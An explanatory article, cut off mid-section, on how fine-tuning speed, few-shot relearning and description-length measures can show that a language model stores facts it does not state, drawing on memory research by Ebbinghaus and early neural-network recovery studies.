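# Fine-tuning speed and few-shot relearning as evidence that a language model already stores a fact

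## What does it mean for a model to store a fact it does not state?

A large language model is a neural network that learns many facts about the world from the text it is trained on. It states some of these facts when a user asks for them but fails to state others, even though they are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These unstated facts are dormant knowledge, which many papers call latent or hidden knowledge. One way to look for dormant knowledge is to train the model a little further, or to put a few solved examples in the prompt, and see how soon the right answer appears. The reasoning is that a fact that appears almost at once was probably already stored. The number of training steps, passes or examples that a model needs is its fitting speed.

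It matters in practice whether a model stores a fact it does not state. If a model gets a date wrong because it never learned the date, its developers need more data or a larger model. If the date is in the weights but the model fails to produce it, they need better ways to elicit it. A developer who has tried to delete a model's knowledge of how to build a weapon will also want to know whether that knowledge is gone or only harder to elicit.

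### From a question to an answer

Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object (the answer), such as France, capital, Paris, an example from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025). A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes only how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, and it has no table of triples to consult.

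Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show how this becomes question answering. The prompt asks who wrote "The Origin of Species" and ends with "A:". The network gives every token a score, u, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

In a good model, "Charles" now has a high probability. If "Charles" is added to the text and the network runs again, "Darwin" becomes the most probable next word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, so if "Charles" had 0.8 and "Darwin" after it had 0.9, the full name would have 0.72.

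A decoding method picks each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax, and lowering it makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn. In a four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, the most probable word has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1.

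A model's printed answer reveals little about the probability distribution behind it, and is sometimes misleading. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) describes a question whose answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model put a total probability of 0.501 on tokens that could begin that name, but split it over several spellings, chiefly "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). The fragment "Mos" had 0.312. Greedy decoding picks the single most likely token, so it chose "Mos" and the model answered incorrectly.

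### Training, prompting and unlearning

Pretraining gives the weights their values. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and its loss on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Gradient descent then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss over a batch of text. Each update is a step, and one full pass through the training data is an epoch. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. For a sense of scale, Jurafsky and Martin cite Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

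Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions with their answers. In one set of very light runs, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, trained a model on 628 questions for six epochs, at learning rates between 0.0000001 and 0.0000032. Many researchers go lighter still by freezing the original weights. They add the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a large weight matrix W and train only B and A. These additions are called low-rank adapters, or LoRA. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a guide from an AI company, adapters typically need a learning rate about ten times larger than full fine-tuning does, and the learning rate is usually the most important setting. Step counts from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable, and the number of steps a model took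 to learn a fact is hard to interpret without knowing how large the steps were and which weights were trained.

In-context examples are solved examples that the user places in the prompt before the real question. They don't change the network's weights and affect only the computation it performs on that prompt. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the examples seem to help mainly by showing the task and the answer format, since even examples with wrong answers can improve results.

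Unlearning is further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a model and keep the rest. Developers use it because retraining from scratch on text without the dangerous material would cost too much. Some methods raise the loss on the unwanted text by running gradient descent backwards, while training normally on text the model should retain. Another method, called RMU, disrupts the model's internal activations on harmful prompts and preserves them on harmless ones. A cruder approach trains the model on wrong answers. Relearning means training the unlearned model again to see whether the knowledge comes back, and how fast.

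### Absent, dormant or stated

For any given fact, a model can be in one of three states: the weights don't store the fact, the weights store it but the model doesn't state it when asked an ordinary question, or the weights store it and the model states it. Only the third is easy to recognise, and even then a correct answer may be a lucky guess. A wrong answer is consistent with either of the first two, so telling them apart requires an account of what it means for weights to store a fact that never appears in the output.

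Deeb and Roger offer a counterfactual definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, the texts that mention the date said so, and the same developers trained the same model in that world. If the resulting weights would differ from the real ones in a predictable way, the real weights contain information about the founding year. Random differences between training runs don't count, because they would arise whichever year was right.

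Put formally, let Y be the answer, treated as a random variable, let θ be the weights after the original training, and let U be the unlearning procedure, so that U(θ) stands for the weights it leaves behind. The procedure has fully removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ);Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, Y holds one bit of uncertainty. Weights from which an ideal reader could always tell the year carry that whole bit. Weights that only ever shifted the odds to three to one would carry about 0.19 bits, and on this definition the fact would still be there, if faintly. The idea extends to a model that nobody has tried to make forget anything: drop U, and a stored fact is one for which I(θ;Y) is above zero.

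Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess, because a model's weights can otherwise carry information about an answer the model has never encountered. Suppose the question is whether the WHO was founded in the twentieth century or the twelfth. A world with the other answer would differ in many other ways, including its history of medicine and diplomacy, and the weights would reflect those differences. The mutual information between the weights and the answer would therefore be well above zero even in a model that had never seen a founding date. Related facts give little help in choosing between 1948 and 1949, so any trace of the answer in the weights must be a trace of the fact itself. Most facts of interest fall between these cases, so when a model learns something quickly, the main alternative to its having already stored the fact is that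 it guessed from related facts.

Nobody can apply the definition directly, because pretraining a large model even once is expensive and the training data come only from the actual world, where the year was 1948. Experimenters use proxies instead, and each proxy detects only the traces that its method can bring out.

### How common is the middle state?

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) provides the broadest evidence, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. As a proxy for storage, it uses a model's ability to reproduce a fact in the context where the fact probably appeared in its training data. For example, one passage about the Scottish band Love and Money breaks off after stating that three former members of another group formed it in 1985 "along with bassist", and the model has to supply the name Bobby Paterson. A second version keeps the passage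 but replaces the unfinished sentence with a question. The model answers each version eight times at temperature 1, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either version are correct. The models had to answer without "thinking" (writing out intermediate reasoning first), because reasoning might let a model work out a fact it had never stored.

To count as known, a fact had to pass a harder test. The researchers took the passage away and asked four questions, two in the direction of the original text (who was the bassist?) and two in reverse (which band did he help to form?). The model had to get more than half of its answers right on every one of the four. Combining the two tests, with and without thinking, gives five profiles:

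- encoding failure, where the model neither encodes nor knows the fact;
- recall failure, where it encodes the fact but does not know it even with thinking;
- recall with thinking;
- direct recall, which needs no thinking;
- inference without encoding, a small remainder in which thinking yields an answer that the encoding test did not find.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the most capable models in the study, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, however, they could not recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts, even though they had encoded them. The table shows percentages of facts and combines recall failure with recall with thinking, since in both cases the model stores the fact but does not state it when asked in the ordinary way. The small remainder is facts the model inferred without having encoded them.

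| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, not recalled directly | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 32.5 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 40.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 33.7 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 25.8 | 72.2 |

In the Gemma 3 rows, which cover one family of open models from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23% as the models grow, while the middle column rises and then levels off. By this test, the smallest model had stored about one in seven of the facts it could not recall directly, while the largest had stored nearly two in three of the facts it could not recall directly. A wrong answer from a larger model is therefore weaker evidence that the fact is missing.

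Some facts labelled "encoded" may be well-informed guesses, because a passage of about a hundred words narrows the possible answers. Calderon and colleagues used an automated filter to pick answers that the passage did not give away, and their results held when they required near-perfect scores instead of a simple majority. However, they did not run the test on a never-trained baseline, a comparable model that had not seen the pages. The effect of thinking is better evidence that the label does seem to track something real. In models trained to use it, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, against at most 20% of those that were not encoded. The number of facts classed as encoded but not directly known depends on a strict definition of knowing, which excludes a fact if the model can name a band's bassist but can't name the band when given the bassist.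 On questions in the original direction alone, GPT-5 still missed about 17% of the facts it had encoded. The tests also used only facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in pretraining, so they probably underestimate how often models fail to encode more obscure material.

Methods that don't use the source passage also find dormant knowledge, though they give different estimates of how much there is. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. They measured how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one, and compared that with the best ranking they could get from the model's output probabilities. The classifier did better by an average of 40% across three models, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above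 every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 samples.

Token probabilities give a looser measure. Yeom and colleagues found that in 16 to 47% of wrong answers, a share that rose with model size, the model had put a probability of at least 0.2 on tokens that could begin the right answer. This share overstates how often the model had stored the fact. In about four-fifths of those errors, the model started with a fitting token but completed the answer wrongly, for example giving Adam Levine instead of Adam Smith, and the probability on "Adam" may have reflected Levine rather than Smith. The errors in which it chose a different opening token despite that probability made up 3 to 10% of all wrong answers.

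Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, intervened at the same point. They supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on multi-token answers, depending on which of 16 open models they used. But the first token could also help a model guess, just as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may say Paris without having known it. To test this, the researchers gave four of the models, for each question, both the correct start and a wrong one of the same type that the model had rated about equally likely. If the token were only a hint, the models should have continued both with equal confidence. They were more confident after the correct start in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is hard to explain unless the weights hold something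 about the answer, but a good part of the corrections could still have been guesses.

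## Why should fast learning be a sign that a fact was stored?

Psychologists used the speed of relearning as a measure of memory long before anyone trained a neural network. Around 1880 Hermann Ebbinghaus, who made the first rigorous experiments on forgetting, learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then timed himself learning the same lists again. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, illustrate his measure, called savings, with a list that takes 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn a day later. The second round saves 5 repetitions out of 25, so savings are 20%. If L is the time the list took at first and L′ the time it took later,

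savings = (L − L′) / L

Savings of zero mean that the old list took as long as a new one.

When relearning lists, Ebbinghaus saved 58% of the original learning time after about 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after 31 days. Dros, who spent 70 hours repeating the experiment on himself, saved 47%, 32% and 4%. His 31-day figure is well below the 20 to 26% that Ebbinghaus and two other replicators saved. Scheduling may have lowered it, since Dros learned all his 31-day lists early in the experiment, when he was learning fastest. Correcting for his gradual slowdown raises it to 14%.

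Savings can reveal a memory that is too weak to recite. *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2023) reanalysed another of Ebbinghaus's experiments, in which he read a set of lists a fixed number of times on one day and learned them fully on the next. New lists took him 1,270 seconds to learn, or roughly 32 readings. Lists he had read eight times the day before, far too few to learn them, took 1,167 seconds, and lists he had read 64 times took 454. He would have failed a recitation test after eight readings, yet those readings left enough of a memory to shorten the next day's learning. A language model with dormant knowledge of a fact would similarly fail to state it but learn it faster.

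Murre and Chessa also worked out what savings measure, on the assumption that memory strength grows at a steady rate v as a person studies. Reciting the list then takes a strength of vL. If a fraction f of that strength survives the wait, relearning has to supply the rest:

vL = f·vL + vL′, so f = (L − L′) / L

Savings therefore equal the fraction of the memory that survived. The assumption fit Ebbinghaus's data well. Murre and Chessa predicted a straight line from his one-day savings, without fitting anything, and it accounted for 99.75% of the variation in his relearning times. But the assumption need not hold for gradient descent, so a model that relearns a fact in half the usual number of steps has not necessarily kept half of it.

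Two other conditions of the method are harder to meet with a language model. Ebbinghaus knew L because he had timed his own first learning. A researcher who asks whether a model ever learned a fact has no such record and must estimate L some other way, such as from a never-trained baseline. The method also fails on easy material. Murre and Dros imagine a person who learns any row of syllables in one reading and forgets it within ten minutes. Since relearning always begins with a reading, this person would need one reading on the second day whether or not the memory had survived. A model that fits new facts in a step or two presents the same problem.

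Ebbinghaus chose nonsense syllables because the meanings in poetry made his results too variable. The syllables were also, in effect, independent facts, because nobody can work out the seventh syllable of a random row from the first six. So if he learned an old row faster than a new one, the advantage could hardly have come from anything except having studied it before.

### Networks that recover what nobody retrained

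In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described how retraining a damaged artificial network on some of its old associations also brought back others. Hinton and Plaut (1987) reproduced and analysed this effect in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*. They paired 100 random ten-digit binary inputs with random ten-digit outputs and trained a small network until it knew every pair, which took 1,300 passes. Then they trained it on five new random pairs for 400 passes without rehearsing the old ones, which made its recall of the old pairs less accurate. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, the other 50 improved nearly as much in the early passes. This held even when they retrained only ten pairs.

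Their explanation is that the network spreads each association over many connections, and each connection serves many associations. Learning the five new pairs shifts those shared weights. Retraining on some old pairs pushes the weights back towards values that once suited all 100. (Each connection in their network had a slow weight and a fast weight that decayed towards zero, but the analysis applies equally to networks with ordinary single weights.)

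The simplest version of the argument has two weights and two associations. The weight settings that satisfy the first association form a straight line, those that satisfy the second form another, and the trained network sits where the lines cross. Now shift the weights a fixed distance in a random direction, to a point on a circle around the crossing. A small amount of retraining on the first association moves them straight towards the first line. From most of the circle, this also brings them closer to the second line, though from two shorter arcs it moves them further away. On average, then, the second association improves even though it is unrelated to the first. This effect depends on the angle between the lines, not the size of the shift, and it vanishes if the lines cross at right angles.

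For a network with no layer of hidden units between input and output, Hinton and Plaut calculated how large the effect should be at the very start of retraining. The directions in which two random associations pull the weights have an expected overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) of 0.25 when the inputs are random zeros and ones. After slight retraining on m associations, the ratio between the gain on one left out and the gain on one retrained is

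0.25m / (1 + 0.25(m − 1))

This is 0.94 for m = 50 and 0.77 for m = 10. The benefit to the untouched associations shrinks as retraining continues, which is a reason to look for recovery early and keep the retraining light.

An untouched item may also improve because the retrained items teach the network something that applies to the rest, which could happen even in a network that had never learned any of them. In *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998), Atkins and Murre called this generalization and reserved the word recovery for gains that depend on the original learning. They found that networks with hidden units recovered items even where there was no generalization, whereas networks without hidden units did not. This calls for some caution about the figure of 0.94, which comes from a network without hidden units. When Atkins and Murre varied the learning conditions,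 the amount of recovery changed along with how far the weights moved back towards their old values.

*Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) turned the effect into a test. A network learns two sets of associations, A₁ and A₂, and partly forgets both. The experimenter measures its error on A₁, retrains it on A₂ only, and measures the error on A₁ again. A drop in that error is the free lunch, because the network improved on A₁ without being retrained on it. Researchers now run much the same test, at a much larger scale, on language models that have undergone unlearning.

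Hinton and Plaut's network had about 2,000 connections and had learned only 100 random pairs, whereas a language model has billions of weights and its facts are interconnected. The early studies show that a network can still store an association after it stops giving the right answer, and that a little training can bring the answer back. Fast learning in a language model can also have other explanations, and how often it reflects a stored fact depends on how often those explanations hold.

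### How much should fast fitting change anyone's mind?

Fast fitting is evidence of storage only so far as models fit stored facts fast more often than they fit unstored ones. Write S for "the weights store the fact" and F for "the model fits it fast", with the researcher fixing in advance what counts as fast. Bayes' rule gives

P(S | F) = P(F | S)·P(S) / [P(F | S)·P(S) + P(F | not S)·P(not S)]

Suppose a researcher estimates, before the test, a 0.3 probability that a fact is stored in a model's weights. Suppose also that models learn 90% of stored facts quickly and 10% of unstored ones. If the model learns this fact quickly, the probability that it was stored rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. The result multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9.

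If models also fit 70% of unstored facts fast, while still fitting 90% of stored facts fast, the probability that a quickly learned fact was stored is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.49), or about 0.36. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.3, so the researcher learns almost nothing from seeing a fact learned fast. An experiment that times only facts known to be stored measures P(F | S) but not how often unstored facts are learned fast, which the ratio also requires. Raising the learning rate can also weaken the evidence, since the likelihood ratio is one when a model fits every fact in one step.

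The starting probability that a fact is stored also matters, and it varies between models. If the researcher starts from the share of unrecalled facts that Calderon and colleagues found to be stored, a fast fit with a likelihood ratio of nine would raise the probability to 0.59 for the smallest Gemma model and 0.94 for the largest. Storage is therefore much more likely in a large model than in a small one with the same learning curve, unless the large model is also quicker at learning facts it has never seen, which it may well be.

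### A head start in probability

Some of the speed comes from the probability the model gave the answer before training. An answer that starts at probability 0.1 has a training loss of 3.3 bits, while one that starts at 1 in 50,000, a blind guess over a vocabulary of that size, has a loss of 15.6 bits. Suppose that each training step doubles the odds on the right answer for both facts. The first answer becomes more likely than all other answers combined after 4 steps and the second after 16, only because the first started at a higher probability.

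Ebbinghaus's savings were a head start of this kind. In Murre and Chessa's derivation, old and new lists gain strength at the same rate, but the old ones start with some strength already. With nonsense syllables, savings were reasonable evidence of memory, because a random list could get a head start only from earlier learning. In a language model, an answer can have a head start for many other reasons. For example, a model that has never encountered an obscure institute may still spread its probability for the founding date over the last two centuries. Each year then starts at about 1 in 200, or 7.6 bits.

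If fitting speed only reflected the starting probability, there would be little reason to train the model at all, since a researcher can read that probability from the untrained model in one run. Speed adds something when two facts start at the same probability and one climbs faster. The useful likelihood ratio is therefore

P(F | S, p₀) / P(F | not S, p₀)

where p₀ is the probability of the right answer before any training. In practice this means comparing facts that start with similar losses, or working out how fast each should rise given its start and looking at what is left over.

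Stored facts may still be learned faster than unstored ones when both answers start with equally low probability. A stored answer can start low because the model expects a different kind of reply, or because it splits its probability between spellings, as with Saint Basil's Cathedral. A few training steps may correct this, and the probability then jumps. The same correction should not produce such a jump for an unstored answer, because the model has not learned the fact. The network studies suggest a further difference, since training on other facts can move the weights back towards settings that suit a stored one. These reasons don't establish how large the gap should be for real facts, so it has to be measured.

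### Three ways to measure fast learning

"The model learned it quickly" can refer to quite different measurements. The most direct is the number of training steps or passes the model needs before it correctly answers a question whose answer is in the training data. This is the modern counterpart of Ebbinghaus's relearning time. Because the training supplies the answer, any sufficiently large network will eventually memorize it, so the number is evidence of storage only when compared with how long a similar unstored fact would have taken.

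Measuring the gain on held-out facts avoids this difficulty. The researcher trains the model on some facts and tests it on others, as Stone and Jupp did with A₂ and A₁. If the facts are independent, the training data contain no information about the held-out answers, so a model that begins to get them right must be drawing on what its weights already contained. Speed matters less here than it does for a trained fact, because even a slow recovery of unguessable answers would be evidence that they were stored. But the test works on groups of facts. If training on 50 facts brings back 30 of the other 50, the result is little evidence about whether any particular fact in the training set was stored.

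The third measurement is the amount of information, in bits, that the model absorbed from the training data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines this measurement to distinguish eliciting knowledge already in the weights from teaching the model new knowledge. If a model improves a lot while absorbing very little information, most of what it needed for the improvement must have been in the model already.

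### Counting the bits

The definition rests on a way of sending answers through a model. Alice has a list of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Both hold identical copies of a model and have agreed on how to train it. For the first question, Alice sends the answer in a code based on the model's current probabilities, so that an answer with probability p costs −log₂ p bits. Bob decodes it, and both train their copies on it in the same way. They go on to the second question with slightly improved models, which are still identical. The total cost of the answers is the prequential description length ("prequential" is short for "predictive sequential"):

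MDL = Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th question, yᵢ its answer, and θᵢ₋₁ the weights just before the model trains on that pair. The sum covers only the first pass through the data. Alice and Bob can make any number of further passes without adding to it, because Bob already has the answers.

Some of those bits taught the model something that carries over to new questions, and some did not. To separate them, Donoway and colleagues measure the average loss of the final model on test questions from the same distribution, L_test, and subtract what n answers would cost at that rate:

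EDL = MDL − n·L_test

The excess description length is the area between the first-pass training curve and a horizontal line at the final test loss, on a graph of loss against training examples. It depends on the training procedure, because a different learning rate changes both the curve and the final test loss, so comparisons need the same procedure throughout.

Random labels are the simplest check. Suppose each answer is picked at random from k options, regardless of the question. A well-calibrated model needs log₂ k bits to encode each training answer and, however long it trains, still needs log₂ k bits for each test answer. The two terms cancel, so the EDL is zero even if the model has memorized the whole training set, because memorizing those answers doesn't help it answer new questions.

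Independent facts that a model has never stored behave just like random labels, which is why EDL is useful here. Take 100 independent facts for training and a similar group for testing, and suppose the loss on each answer starts at 12 bits, a probability of about 1 in 4,000. Consider first a model that stores all of these facts but doesn't state them. Its loss is 12 bits on each of the first five training answers. By then it has learned what kind of answer is expected, and its loss on each of the other 95 is 1 bit, so the description length is 60 + 95 = 155 bits. If the final test loss is 1 bit per answer, the EDL is 155 − 100 = 55 bits, and the probability of a correct answer on the test facts, which never appeared in the training data, has risen from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 2.

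If the model does not already store the facts, learning one answer does not help it predict the next. Each of the 100 answers takes 12 bits to encode, the test loss stays at 12 bits, and the EDL is 1,200 − 1,200 = 0. Further passes can still bring the training loss to zero, so testing only the trained facts would show success whether or not the model already stored them. Too many passes can even make the EDL negative. If memorizing the training set made the model confidently wrong on other questions and raised its test loss to 13 bits, the EDL would be 1,200 − 1,300 = −100.

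Another toy model from Donoway and colleagues suggests how five answers could unlock a hundred. A learner is undecided between eight rules, each of which predicts a different answer to the next question. The right answer carries 3 bits of information and rules out all but one rule, which then determines the answer to every later question. A pretrained model may be in a similar position. It could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", or remark that this is a simple addition problem, and one example may be enough to show which response is wanted. The example carries few bits but has a large effect because it points to an ability the model already has.

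This measurement can be badly wrong if the model is also learning the answer format. A model may have to learn that answers are bare years, or that each begins with "The answer is", and it learns this quickly from a few examples. Suppose that 4 of the 12 bits in the example above were uncertainty about format, and that the model stores none of the facts. The first five answers take 12 bits each and the remaining 95 take 8, for a total of 820. The test loss falls to 8, so the EDL is 820 − 800 = 20 bits, and held-out answers become more probable only because the model has learned the format. Ebbinghaus had a similar problem, because people get faster at learning nonsense syllables simply by practising the procedure, so he practised at length before he began. Donoway and colleagues similarly recommend teaching the model the format separately, or scoring only the tokens that carry the answer.

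The result also depends heavily on whether the test questions cover new facts or the trained ones. Suppose the test asks for the same 100 unstored facts in different words, and repeated training passes have reduced the loss to 1 bit per fact. The EDL is now 1,200 − 100 = 1,100 bits, because the model has learned 100 new facts and the test covers them.

| What the model stores | What the test asks | MDL | 100 × test loss | EDL |
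|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts | Other stored facts | 155 | 100 | 55 |
| None of them | Other facts | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| None, and the format is new | Other facts | 820 | 800 | 20 |
| None of them | The trained facts, reworded | 1,200 | 100 | 1,100 |

A low EDL on its own is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the model needed hardly any information because it already had the knowledge, or that it found nothing to generalize from. The test loss distinguishes the two cases, since it falls from 12 bits to 1 in the first row and doesn't change in the second. Even the first row proves storage only if the facts are independent. If all 100 answers followed a simple rule that the model could work out from five examples, that row would contain exactly the same numbers.

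Donoway and colleagues report a control that partly addresses this. When they randomly shuffled a task's labels, the EDL fell to nearly zero. For facts, a researcher could give each question the answer to another question of the same kind. The answers would keep their format and overall frequencies but would no longer match their questions. Any gain that remains after the shuffle cannot come from stored facts. However, the control does not separate memory from inference, because shuffling makes both stored facts and inferred rules useless for predicting the answers.

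### Measurements on language models

The companion study, *Bits That Count* (ICML, 2026), measured EDL across several families of language models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example produced a large part of the best performance the model could reach.

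Donoway and colleagues report that the same experiments used Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model called TinyStories-1B. As the training set grew, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation, because later examples added little, but rose at first in teaching. They account for the rise with a toy model in which a task has many separate components and the learner has to see each at least once. Examples become more valuable as the learner sees more of the components, and only later become redundant.

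In their most persuasive experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, in a different notation, then measured how much information it needed for the target task. The earlier training reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Training on the target task, which had looked like teaching the model something new, now looked like eliciting what it already knew. The researchers knew the model already had the skill because they had taught it themselves.

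*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measures how many parameters have to change to improve a model's performance. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions. That few parameters cannot hold much new knowledge, so the improvement must come mostly from what the other parameters already contained. Part of the gap could still come from output format, which takes very few bits to learn.

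Both studies mostly concern skills, and applying their results to single facts is a large step. One procedure for multiplication serves every multiplication problem, so a single example can lead to thousands of correct answers, whereas learning that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 doesn't help a model give any other founding date. Learning a new notation quickly because the model can already multiply is clearly elicitation, but a model that learns a date quickly because it knows the surrounding history may never have stored the date.

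The argument from small numbers of parameters could be applied to facts more strictly than the argument from speed. A hundred parameters of 32 bits each can hold at most 3,200 bits, enough for 266 independent facts at 12 bits each. In practice they would hold far fewer. At one bit per parameter, around the level at which Donoway and colleagues saw small adapters begin to struggle with new material, they would have room for eight. If training a hundred parameters made a model state a thousand independent facts it had not stated before, most of those facts must already have been in the weights, however many steps the training took.

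## Do models learn facts faster when they already half know them?

To measure how much faster a model fits stored facts, researchers have to sort facts into stored and unstored before training. Nobody can do this by inspecting the weights, so researchers usually ask the model each question many times and count how often it answers correctly. A fact it gets right only occasionally counts as half known. The researchers then fine-tune the model on all the facts and record which ones it gets right first.

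Much later work copies the version that Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, set up. They took questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata triples, on 12 relations such as birthplace, spouse and record label, and put them to a PaLM 2 base model from Google. Each question went into ten different prompts, each with four solved examples of the same relation. For every prompt they took the greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5, which makes 170 answers per fact. Their scheme, SLiCK (short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), sorts the facts into four categories:

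- HighlyKnown, where all ten greedy answers are right;
- MaybeKnown, where some greedy answers are right;
- WeaklyKnown, where no greedy answer is right but at least one sampled answer is;
- Unknown, where all 170 answers are wrong.

When asked for the capital of Toledo District, for example, the model answered Belmopan with some prompts and the correct Punta Gorda with others, so the fact is MaybeKnown. When asked where Benedict is located, it answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas but never the correct Hubbard County, so that fact is Unknown. Of the 81,700 training questions, 24% were HighlyKnown, 25% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 34% Unknown. WeaklyKnown is closest to dormant knowledge, because the model's most likely answer is always wrong but it can sometimes produce the right one.

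Gekhman and colleagues then trained copies of the model on 6,142 facts for 50 epochs, varying the share of Unknown facts and grouping the other three categories as Known. In every mixture, the model fitted the Unknown facts much more slowly than the Known ones. Its accuracy on separate development questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had fitted most of the Known facts but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. By epoch 50 it had fitted all the facts. Learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower led to the same conclusions.

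This contrast is less useful for detecting dormant knowledge than it sounds. The model already answered the HighlyKnown facts correctly when given four examples, so to fit them it only had to learn to answer without the examples. The relevant comparison is between WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts, and only about a quarter of the Known facts in the training pool were WeaklyKnown. The paper plots a separate training curve for each category in an appendix but gives no fitting times for them.

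*Gradual Learning* (2024) reports results for two other models, though it measures progress after several epochs instead of the time taken to learn. In Qwen2-7B, 19% of the WeaklyKnown training facts had moved up to MaybeKnown, compared with 2.7% of the Unknown ones. In Llama 3 8B, the shares were 35% and 7.7%. The half-known facts were therefore roughly four to seven times as likely to reach MaybeKnown, but they also started closer to it.

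### Fast and slow fitting can come apart

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with only the two extremes, 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown ones. The main results come from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which answered nearly all the HighlyKnown training facts correctly within one or two epochs. Its accuracy on the Unknown facts rose later, eventually reaching 95%. As it rose, accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts, held out of training, fell from a peak of 93% to 78%.

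They then repeated the training with most of the network frozen. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to store much of the factual knowledge. The table shows the final accuracy, in percent, for each set of weights they trained.

| Weights trained | Unknown, trained | HighlyKnown, trained | HighlyKnown, held out |
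|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |

When only the attention layers were trainable, the model learned to answer in the required form but learned almost none of the new facts, although it saw them as often as before. Fast and slow fitting therefore seem to be partly separate processes that differ in more than speed. This suggests a sharper test than counting epochs, which is to train a model in a way that can hardly add facts. If the model still learns a fact, it probably stored that fact already.

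Nobody has yet shown that this works for dormant facts, because the model could already state every known fact in that training set before training. The separation may also be less clean in larger models. For models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Kaplan and colleagues write that training the whole attention block still taught the model enough new facts to cause forgetting, and that they had to train only one of the block's weight matrices.

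The forgetting matters when fitting speed is used as evidence, because training long enough to teach the Unknown facts damages the stored ones. To find out what drives the damage, Kaplan and colleagues invented up to a million places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes. The model learned all of them in both cases. At a million facts, accuracy on held-out real facts fell by 39 percentage points with the realistic names and by about 4 with the codes. In the original experiment, a penalty that kept the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy reduced the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2 and barely affected how many new facts the model learned. Without this kind of protection, the first few epochs are the safest time to look for stored facts.

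### Does training on other facts bring the unknown ones out?

If the model never stored the Unknown facts, it should fit them slowly and fail to answer questions about them after training on something else. Gekhman and colleagues checked this by training models on one category at a time and testing them on held-out facts that shared no subject or object with the training set. The table gives the percentage of held-out questions that each model answered correctly, first when development accuracy peaked and then after 50 epochs. The last row is for a model trained on the categories in their natural proportions.

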